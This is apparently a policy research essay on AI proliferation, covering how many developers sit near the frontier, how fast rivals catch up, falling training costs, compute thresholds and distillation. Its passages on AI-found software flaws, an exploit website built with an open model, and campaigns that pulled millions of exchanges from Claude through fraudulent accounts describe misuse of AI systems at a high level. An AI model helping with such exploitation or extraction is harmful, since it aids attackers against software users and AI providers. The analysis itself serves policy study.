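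In their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short restrictions can help by giving defenders time, but they estimate that restrictions can now provide a few months at most, which makes preparation urgent. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and that anyone could download them. Defenders used these programs too, and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. They admit that the early internet was less secure, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major shopping sites.

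### Low's objection to counting firms

In *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*, Low (2025) focuses on who controls the leading developer and is less concerned with the spread of models. Low is responding to "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project's scenario in which one company's executives make nearly all the important decisions until the American government steps in.

Low argues that such a company would depend on too many others to act alone. In the scenario, the company spends its revenue on more computing power and never makes a profit, so it would have to keep going back to investors, cloud companies and chip makers. Low cites the struggle between OpenAI's board and Altman. The board proved weak, but Altman could not have won without Microsoft's support.

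The company would also need customers. The scenario draws on a forecast that OpenAI could reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027, partly by selling automated workers for $2,000 to $20,000 a month. Low doubts that anyone could charge that much with rivals less than a year behind. To earn more, the company would need many other firms to adapt its models to particular businesses, and serving those firms would take computing power away from its own research. Progress would slow, and more of the economic power would be outside the company.

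This is an objection to counting projects by firm. It does not imply that many actors could train a dangerous system, since a developer with many partners can still be the only one with the weights. Low's argument also gives some support to the control claim. If a developer depends on a few large investors and suppliers, a government may be able to influence it through them. Low regards these dependencies as a way to steer laboratories away from using AI to improve itself.

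But dependence may not make a developer more careful. An investor who has paid for rapid growth may press for an early release, and a cloud company that profits from selling computing power has little reason to ask for a pause. One reader objected that groups of existing AI systems doing research together might reach superintelligence without such an ecosystem. Low concedes that the economic constraints increasingly break down once superintelligence exists, so they would do little to restrain a leader that reaches it quickly.

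### When attack is easier than defence

All of these writers have to answer the possibility that one reckless person could do more damage than everyone else could prevent. Bostrom imagines that engineering a destructive microorganism becomes cheap while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. If many independent actors can make the organism, one of them will probably release it eventually, through an accident, a war, a blackmail attempt or a wish to end the world. Giving everyone else the same ability would not help. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, published soon after OpenAI's launch, made the point as satire. In his story, elites worry that one country might monopolise atomic weapons, so they send every household instructions for building them, and the world is destroyed in less than a week.

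Suppose ten groups can attempt a biological attack, and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. On average, one attack succeeds every ten years. If AI raises the number of groups to 10,000 and nothing else changes, a hundred attacks succeed every year. To get back to one a decade, defenders would have to adapt enough to cut each group's annual chance of success to 1 in 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor write that defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against the AI-assisted kind. That may be true of each attempt, but defences that were adequate against ten groups could still fail badly against thousands.

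Their better answer is that access to a model is not enough to carry out an attack. A would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get. If 10,000 groups have the instructions but only twenty can obtain the ingredients, at most twenty could attack, so the estimated risk is much lower. The balance between attack and defence also varies by field, and spending on defence can shift it.

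Toner answers that a dangerous capability will not stay scarce merely because its spread would be terrible. This is a good reason to doubt that restriction can last permanently, but it supports adaptation only where adaptation can succeed. If no affordable defence exists, every month of delay is valuable, and there is a much stronger case for Barnett's proposal to prevent anyone from training the first such model.

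### Can defences be ready in time?

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether defenders can finish their work before a capability spreads. Cybersecurity provided the first serious test in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports the company's claim that the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it first to a small group of organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

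Some of them used the time well. Mozilla released a version of Firefox with repairs for 271 flaws that Mythos had found, about four times what it normally fixes in a year, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. But finding flaws sped up much more than repairing them, as Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* observed. Developers have to test a repair before releasing it, and the organisations that use the software have to install it without interrupting their work.

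Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, warn that a head start will be wasted unless governments decide whom to help first, turn the models into usable tools and get those tools to organisations without their own experts. Hospitals, water utilities and ports have old equipment and few security staff, so early access to a model does little for them. Ee and Kraprayoon compare the danger to China's "zero Covid" policy, which held back the virus for two years but left many elderly people poorly protected when it ended.

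In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, so the buffer was short. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, judged that it had passed the level that made Mythos alarming. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of harm and wrote that an open Mythos in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

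A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. The specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a Firefox user's computer as soon as the user visited it. An attacker would still have to lure people to such a site, and Lambert thought the trouble had so far mostly affected companies running large digital products.

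By the end of October, the buffer had been long enough to avoid a general collapse but not to finish the repairs. That is mildly encouraging for Toner's approach, though a few weeks is not long for criminals to learn what a new model can do. Governments also may not use the next buffer any better. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a president acting alone can restrict a company, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on controlling access may draw money and political attention away from resilience.

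Biology would be a harder test, and Lawfare expects it to come next as laboratories train models for biological research. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured before anyone can receive it. Seven months would probably not be enough. But masks, disease monitoring and factories that can switch quickly between vaccines would help even against pathogens that nobody has designed yet, so governments can start on them before the buffer begins.

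## How many developers have been at the frontier

One way to test the frontier claim is to choose a measure of capability, decide how many months behind the leader a developer can be and still qualify as frontier, and count the developers within that limit. The count depends heavily on the limit and somewhat on the measure.

### How the count changes with the permitted lag

Epoch AI publishes a suitable measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year.

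Let *b_d*(*t*) be the best score of any model that developer *d* has released by date *t*. The developer's lag is the time since somebody else first released a better one:

lag_*d*(*t*) = *t* − (first date on which another developer's model scored above *b_d*(*t*))

If nobody has released a better one, the lag is zero. On 13 August 2026, for example, the best model from the Chinese developer Moonshot was Kimi K3, at 157.3. OpenAI had passed that score on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6, so Moonshot was a little over five months behind. The same rule, applied to every developer in the index, gives these counts for that day:

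| Permitted lag | Developers counted | Who joins at this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Anthropic |
| 3 months | 2 | OpenAI |
| 6 months | 5 | Moonshot, Google, Alibaba |
| 9 months | 9 | xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai |
| 12 months | 10 | Thinking Machines |
| 18 months | 12 | MiniMax, Nvidia |

The same scores could support a count of one, two, five or ten developers at the frontier. The clearest gap comes after the first two. Anthropic (162.5) and OpenAI (161.7) were within a point of each other, while the next six developers scored between 155.2 and 157.3. The gap between OpenAI and Moonshot was equal to almost four months of progress at the recent rate.

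Small errors could make the six-month count anything from two to eight. A difference of 0.3 points puts Alibaba inside the limit and xAI outside it, although Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for each is almost four points wide. First place is also uncertain. An earlier table from Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the September data put it 0.8 points behind.

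The number of countries changes less than the number of developers. Both leaders are American, Chinese developers join at just over five months, and France becomes the third country at almost 20 months, with Mistral.

### Lists of AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

Earlier writers had no common scale like this one, and some counted projects that aimed at AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. Nearly all of the increase came from better searching. Using newer methods, the 2020 survey found that 70 projects had been active in 2017, 57 of which were still active in 2020.

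A project qualified if it described itself as working on AGI, or if it was trying to build something that would count as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It also needed some visible activity in the previous three years, such as a blog post. A project that had disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many of these groups to examine individually, and they would have far outnumbered the other projects.

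These rules suited a survey of projects' goals, nationalities and attitudes to safety, but they make the total a poor guide to how many developers were at the frontier. A project with a few people and a website counted the same as DeepMind, although the largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain research projects based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. A company that had trained one of the best language models in the world could have been left off the list because it had never mentioned AGI.

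Fitzgerald and colleagues did not measure capability, which they thought arguably mattered more than size, because they could not judge it from public statements. They also cited Armstrong and colleagues' race model as a reason to count projects. But setting *n* = 72 in that model would be a mistake, because every team in the model is a serious contender and most of the 72 projects were small. The surveys show that many groups wanted to build AGI in 2017 and 2020, but not whether three of them were near the frontier or fifteen.

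### How soon rivals matched the leader

Timing is easier to establish than numbers in this early period, though even the timing can mislead. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, about seven months after GPT-3 appeared, but published nothing about it for another year. From 2023 onwards, Epoch AI's scores make it possible to date the moment when another developer first matched each leading model. Some of the results are:

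| Leading model | Released | First rival to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 50 weeks |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 5 weeks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 weeks |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 19 weeks |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
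| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7 weeks |

GPT-4's lead was exceptional. Anthropic ended it in February 2024, passing GPT-4 by only 0.3 points. Google passed GPT-4 in May, Meta and Mistral in July, and Alibaba in September. By the end of the year, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek had also passed it.

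Sixteen models led the index between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The median time before another developer matched one of them was 90 days. The shortest was 16 days, when OpenAI's o3 matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longest was 31 weeks, for o3, though xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 12 weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports more turnover, with 17 changes of leading model since February 2024 and a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Those figures include companies overtaking their own models. In Epoch AI's September data, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead to a different company, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ever held it. OpenAI led continuously from September 2024 to March 2025, from April to November 2025 and from December 2025 to June 2026.

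A developer can hold first place for six or seven months without being that far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI did so partly by releasing new models just in time. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell 0.1 points short of OpenAI's previous best, and OpenAI released a better model the same day.

### Other measures of the gap in 2026

The differences between models are much smaller when people compare their answers than on Epoch AI's tests. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote for the better of two answers, and the site turns their votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the ratings for March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google, 1,481 for OpenAI, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. By the usual chess formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time, and to DeepSeek's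 about 61 per cent.

On Epoch AI's index at the end of that month, OpenAI was first and DeepSeek was more than eleven months behind. Both results can be right, because two models may answer an everyday question equally well even though one is far better at long programming tasks. The strategies in this debate mostly concern difficult work, so for them the Arena ratings probably make the frontier look too crowded. Lags also differ between skills. Barry estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, while Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026.

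On 10 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was nearly five points ahead of any other developer's best model, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to one point by 17 July. Anthropic had 60, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57 and xAI 54, and Z.ai and Meta had 51 each. The number of developers above 50 had risen from two to six in six weeks. The shrinking lead is better evidence that the leaders were not pulling away, because the number of developers above a fixed score would probably have risen eventually even if they had been.

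The order below the top two changed quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third, followed by xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, 53. By November Anthropic was ahead again, with Artificial Analysis scoring Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered the index in second place, and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44.

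Artificial Analysis changed its tests between July and November, so its scores from those two months are not directly comparable. The measured gap between Meta and Anthropic was 9 points in July and 21 in November. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 at its second-highest setting on 2 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but on the November scale it scores only 37 at its highest setting (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.3*).

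Comparing models on one version of the index avoids this problem. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by early September, scores 57 on the later scale (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*). Muse Wonder scores 44, so Meta was at least two months behind OpenAI in November, and possibly much further. That score is not for Muse Wonder Full, Meta's stronger model, which may have been closer.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

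Rankings include only models that testers can use, and companies sometimes hold back their best ones. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best released model was tenth on the Artificial Analysis index in early September 2026. Google had still not released its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, although its chief executive had said it would arrive in June. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had fallen months behind or was just slow to release the models it had. By mid-November, it had released several Gemini 4 models.

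Delayed releases can even reverse the apparent order of developers. Judged by released models, OpenAI led throughout April and May 2026, and Anthropic overtook it on 9 June with Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos in April and given it to selected organisations, and Artificial Analysis describes Fable 5 as the first public model of the same class. Anthropic may therefore have been level with OpenAI or ahead of it two months before this appeared in the public scores. Google's 16 days in first place in 2025 are also doubtful, because OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, more than three months before Google released the model that took the lead.

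Published research occasionally reveals something about the systems that companies use internally. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the proofs. They are weak evidence that the two companies' systems were about equally good at mathematics, since they cover only one problem. The shared date may also exaggerate how close the companies were, because one could have had its proof for weeks and published it on hearing that the other was about to.

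### Whether AI-assisted research will widen the leads

AI systems that greatly accelerated AI research could widen or shrink leads. Bostrom argued that a leader that speeds up first can turn a lead of months into a large advantage in capability. But if the acceleration reaches everyone at once, as the wind reaches both cars in Kokotajlo's comparison, the follower trails by less time. A company that sells access to its best AI research assistant gives its rivals some of the benefit.

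Google DeepMind's measurements showed little acceleration as of October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

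The Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu was more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI had become useful in most of the work without yet speeding up overall progress, or if things had changed in a few weeks. The October account is stronger evidence because it rests on measurements, whereas an executive has commercial reasons to make recent products sound remarkable. Still, AI may have contributed even if the rate was steady, since progress might have slowed without it.

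The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, drew a bolder conclusion. All of its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That laboratory's lead would grow if it alone were getting faster. If its rivals were a few months from the same speed-up, its lead might stay the same in months but become much larger in capability.

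Released models had not shown such a change by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI found that a straight line fitted the best scores well from September 2024 to June 2026, and in mid-August the best released model was two points below that line's projection. This is reasonable evidence against a runaway leader by then, but it doesn't rule out one that kept its best models private. A first sign of a runaway leader would be rivals taking longer and longer to match each new leading model, which had not happened by August.

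### The frontier claim by date

The rule used for August 2026 also works for earlier dates, but Epoch AI's data begin too late in 2023 to give a twelve-month figure for the end of that year.

| Date | Within 3 months of the leader | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 31 December 2024 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 31 December 2025 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 13 August 2026 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

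The frontier claim was true at all four dates if the frontier means developers within three months of the best. With a six-month limit it was still true, but the number varied. At the end of 2024 there were six: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Microsoft. A year later there were three, because DeepSeek and xAI were more than eight months behind and Microsoft was much further back. With a one-year limit, there have been eight to ten since 2024. A regulator could inspect that many, but a plan that needed all of them to agree would be much harder to carry out. There is no comparable count for 2017. In 2020, OpenAI had the only published model of GPT-3's kind, although DeepMind had almost caught up in private by the end of the year.

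The stronger claim, that there is one clear leader, was true of OpenAI from March 2023 until February 2024. OpenAI was also more than three months ahead at the end of 2024, when it had the first reasoning models. No developer has since had a lead as long and as wide as GPT-4's, at least among released models. Anthropic led in November 2026, but OpenAI had matched it only two months earlier.

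## How many developers could train a model of a given capability

The number of developers with a model at GPT-4's level rose from one in March 2023 to nine at the end of 2024. But OpenAI was then still the only developer within three months of the frontier.

### Cheaper training and bigger budgets

Pilz and colleagues explain this pattern with two effects of the same improvements. The access effect lets more developers reach a fixed capability, and the performance effect lets the biggest spenders reach higher capabilities. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in AI chips doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of that test by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

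Suppose a training run costs $100 million today, and the same result gets three times cheaper every year. After three years it costs

$100 million / 3³ ≈ $3.7 million

If the cost of training a model of a given capability fell threefold each year, a model that cost $100 million would cost about $3.7 million three years later, which many universities and small companies could afford. But a leader that kept spending $100 million would by then get 27 times as much for its money. If it also tripled its budget each year, it would be spending $2.7 billion and getting 729 times as much. The newcomers would have the old capability but remain far behind the frontier.

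Leading developers have raised their budgets even faster than this. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Only part of that paid for training, since Anthropic also runs its models for customers.

Pilz and colleagues add that some abilities appear abruptly after a small increase in training compute. If a dangerous ability appears this way, the training claim depends on how quickly others follow the first developer.

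Besides money, developers trying to match a leading model need to know how it was trained. In 2019 OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it revealed almost none of this for GPT-4. Other developers had to rediscover GPT-4's methods or hire people who knew them.

### How GPT-3 spread

The most detailed history of such a catch-up concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities, presents case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven resembled GPT-3 in design and purpose and were about as capable or better. The other two were weaker but interesting for other reasons.

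DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3 and share the weights, which took until 23 months after publication. Researchers could download its model, OPT-175B, if Meta approved their request. EleutherAI, an independent group, had also tried to replicate GPT-3, without success.

Cottier estimated what the original and the replication cost, with 90 per cent confidence intervals:

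| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final run fell by a factor of about seven in two years, or 2.7 a year. Better chips account for much of this, since Meta's could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Meta did not benefit from the main algorithmic advance of the period, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Cottier estimated that the advance would have cut the cost by another factor of three, to roughly $600,000.

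Cottier was 85 per cent confident that only well-funded companies and their partners had developed publicly known models like GPT-3 in the two years after GPT-3 appeared. Each developer was either a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or such a company working with academics or a state body. Cottier identified nine such models besides GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and the eleven came from nine groups: OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Meta, Baidu, Naver, Inspur, AI21 Labs, and Microsoft working with Nvidia.

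That finding counts only developers publicly known to have trained such a model. It would miss a company or government that trained one in secret, and it leaves out developers that could have trained one but had not. Cottier thought DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers when GPT-3 appeared, and mainly lacked the insight that a model of this size would be so useful. So at least three laboratories could have trained GPT-3 in May 2020, though only OpenAI had. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have made the discovery about six months later, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months.

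Money could partly replace skill. Cottier thought that replicating GPT-3 in 2022 with about $2 million for compute would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, a developer could have made more mistakes and would have needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. Some groups also got their computing power from sponsors. For example, French research agencies gave €3 million for BLOOM, a model similar in size to GPT-3 that anyone could download.

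The cost of a final run therefore understates what a newcomer needs. GPT-3's total compute cost about four times as much as its final run, and OPT-175B's about three and a half times. At those ratios, the $3.7 million run in the example would need a compute budget of $13–15 million. Epoch AI found that final runs also used a minority of research and development compute at two later followers, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. In theory, followers should need fewer experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax's figures fit that idea, but Z.ai's do not.

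### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The example assumed that training gets three times cheaper a year. That is the low end of the range that Barnett cites for algorithmic progress, which leaves out cheaper chips and goes up to 60 times. Over three years, the choice between these rates matters enormously:

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
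|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 10 times | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 16 times | $6.3 million | $390,000 | $24,000 |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $460 |

The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, which covered only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the 95 per cent interval for that figure as 1.5 to 64. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models evaluated on different tests on one scale, estimates a factor of 6 a year by its main method and 20 by another.

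The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft treaty on training limits. Scher measured how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is the right measure for the training claim. Most earlier researchers mainly studied how much algorithmic improvements advance the frontier. Matching an existing model is easier, because followers know that the result is possible and can train on data produced by the stronger model.

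For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, Scher found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. On these lines, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of between 2 and about 30,000 a year. The median was 16, and a mean weighted by his own judgement of each line was close to 60.

Some of these lines are short or pass through only two models. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, three run from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to the summer of 2025. They give rates of 9, 11 and 16 times a year, and are probably the best guide to the rate over several years. A rate of 60 seems much less believable over such a period, since it would cut the cost of a $100 million run to about $460 in three years.

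A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. When Scher left them out, the mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but forecast that the compute needed to match a September 2025 model from DeepSeek would fall about 13-fold in a year. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. The review in *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives about 10-fold, with an interval of 2 to 50.

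*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, attributes less of the progress to algorithms themselves. It roughly estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the switch to the Transformer, the design that modern language models use. Much of the remaining progress came from better data. In one example, matching GPT-2 cost $73 in early 2026, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. That 600-fold fall, a factor of 2.5 a year, is partly due to cheaper hardware.

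Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. Epoch AI describes experiments in which a modern Transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If the benefit of other improvements also grows with scale, they help most at budgets that few developers have. If progress comes mainly from better data, a developer trying to catch up has to buy that data, produce it or get it from a stronger model.

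A rate of about 10 times a year seems a reasonable central estimate for followers, though the true figure could easily be 3 or 20. Even a rate of 3 would make the training claim true only temporarily. Higher rates mostly shorten the time a regulator or leading developer has to act.

### How many models and developers have passed a fixed line

The compute that developers have used is a more direct but cruder check. Kumar and Manning expected 45 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025 and 77 by the end of 2026, with a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028.

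Epoch AI had identified 33 such models by mid-2025, up from 24 at the end of 2024. That increase took the count almost halfway to Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2025, so their forecast was on course. But the list ends there, so it covers only the first few months of a four-year forecast. Epoch AI also found 22 models that were probably below the threshold but might have been above it. Where developers disclosed too little, it often estimated a model's compute from its test scores, a method with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

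The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP has begun to grow in the same way. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first such model in its data, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24. The two forecasts are close, but neither is independent confirmation of the other, because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's data.

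There are far fewer developers than models. The 33 models came from only 12 developers, and three of those made 19 of them:

| Developer | Models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai, Inflection | 2 each |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 1 each |

If the ratio of developers to models stayed the same, the median forecast of 165 models would mean 60 developers by the end of 2028. That is probably too high, because established companies keep releasing new models. The forecast still suggests that the number of developers will grow.

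Counting developers by compute leaves out DeepSeek, which is missing from the table even though it had passed GPT-4's score by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its V3.2-Exp model of September 2025 with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the figure for GPT-4. A regulator that watched only for training runs above 10^25 FLOP would have missed DeepSeek.

### Learning from a stronger model

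DeepSeek and other followers can save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A company that distils a rival's model rather than its own pays only for access to the teacher, not for its training.

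Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An American government memorandum of April 2026, quoted by the think tank CNAS (2026), describes deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns of this kind, mainly from China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways.

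These reports show that distillation is common, but not how much followers depend on it. If each of the sixteen million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train its V3 model. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it might still be valuable afterwards, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use software tools.

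The AI researcher Beren argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that answers from a leading model give a trailing developer an excellent start in training a model to reason, but that they are not the main reason for Chinese progress and that losing them would not greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that training on such answers brings large gains for some abilities and modest ones for others.

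The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so. One unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, building on a smaller model it already had, and said the new design matched models about three or four times the size. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that blocking distillation delays a follower by months and does not stop it.

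Computing power may be harder to replace. The Business Times also reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if new American rules cut it off from chips in overseas data centres. Chinese laboratories have worked hard to need fewer chips. Kyle Chan told a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that efficiency was much more central to their research than to that of American laboratories, largely out of necessity.

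American companies also cannot cut off access to every model that other developers could distil. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers increasingly learn from open-weight models, which may be easier to distil because developers can modify them. Epoch AI measured a four-month lag for open models, so a follower that lost access to Claude could distil an open model only slightly behind it, without needing an account that someone could block.

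Distillation is much less useful for taking the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying rivals' methods and outputs mainly helps developers with little compute to catch up. Many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier since 2023 by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

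So distillation cannot help anyone reach a danger level first, but it can help the second and third developers get there sooner. How much sooner depends partly on the first developer. Rivals can try to train their own models on the dangerous model's outputs if the first developer sells access to it, but not if that developer uses it only internally and keeps the outputs secret.

### The training claim by date

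GPT-3 and GPT-4 spread at a similar pace. Nine groups had trained a model like GPT-3 two years after OpenAI published it, and nine developers had matched GPT-4's score 21 months after its release. The two counts use different measures, since Cottier's count for GPT-3 considered design and compute as well as ability. Still, excluding OpenAI, eight followers in about two years is somewhat more than the five that Yudkowsky guessed for a far more dangerous system.

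By August 2026, at least 14 developers had released models that scored above GPT-4. Some may have started from published weights or relied heavily on distillation, so fewer may have been able to train such a model from scratch. But many more could afford to try. If GPT-4 cost $100 million, an equivalent run would have cost $3.7 million by March 2026 even at the slowest rate of decline in the table.

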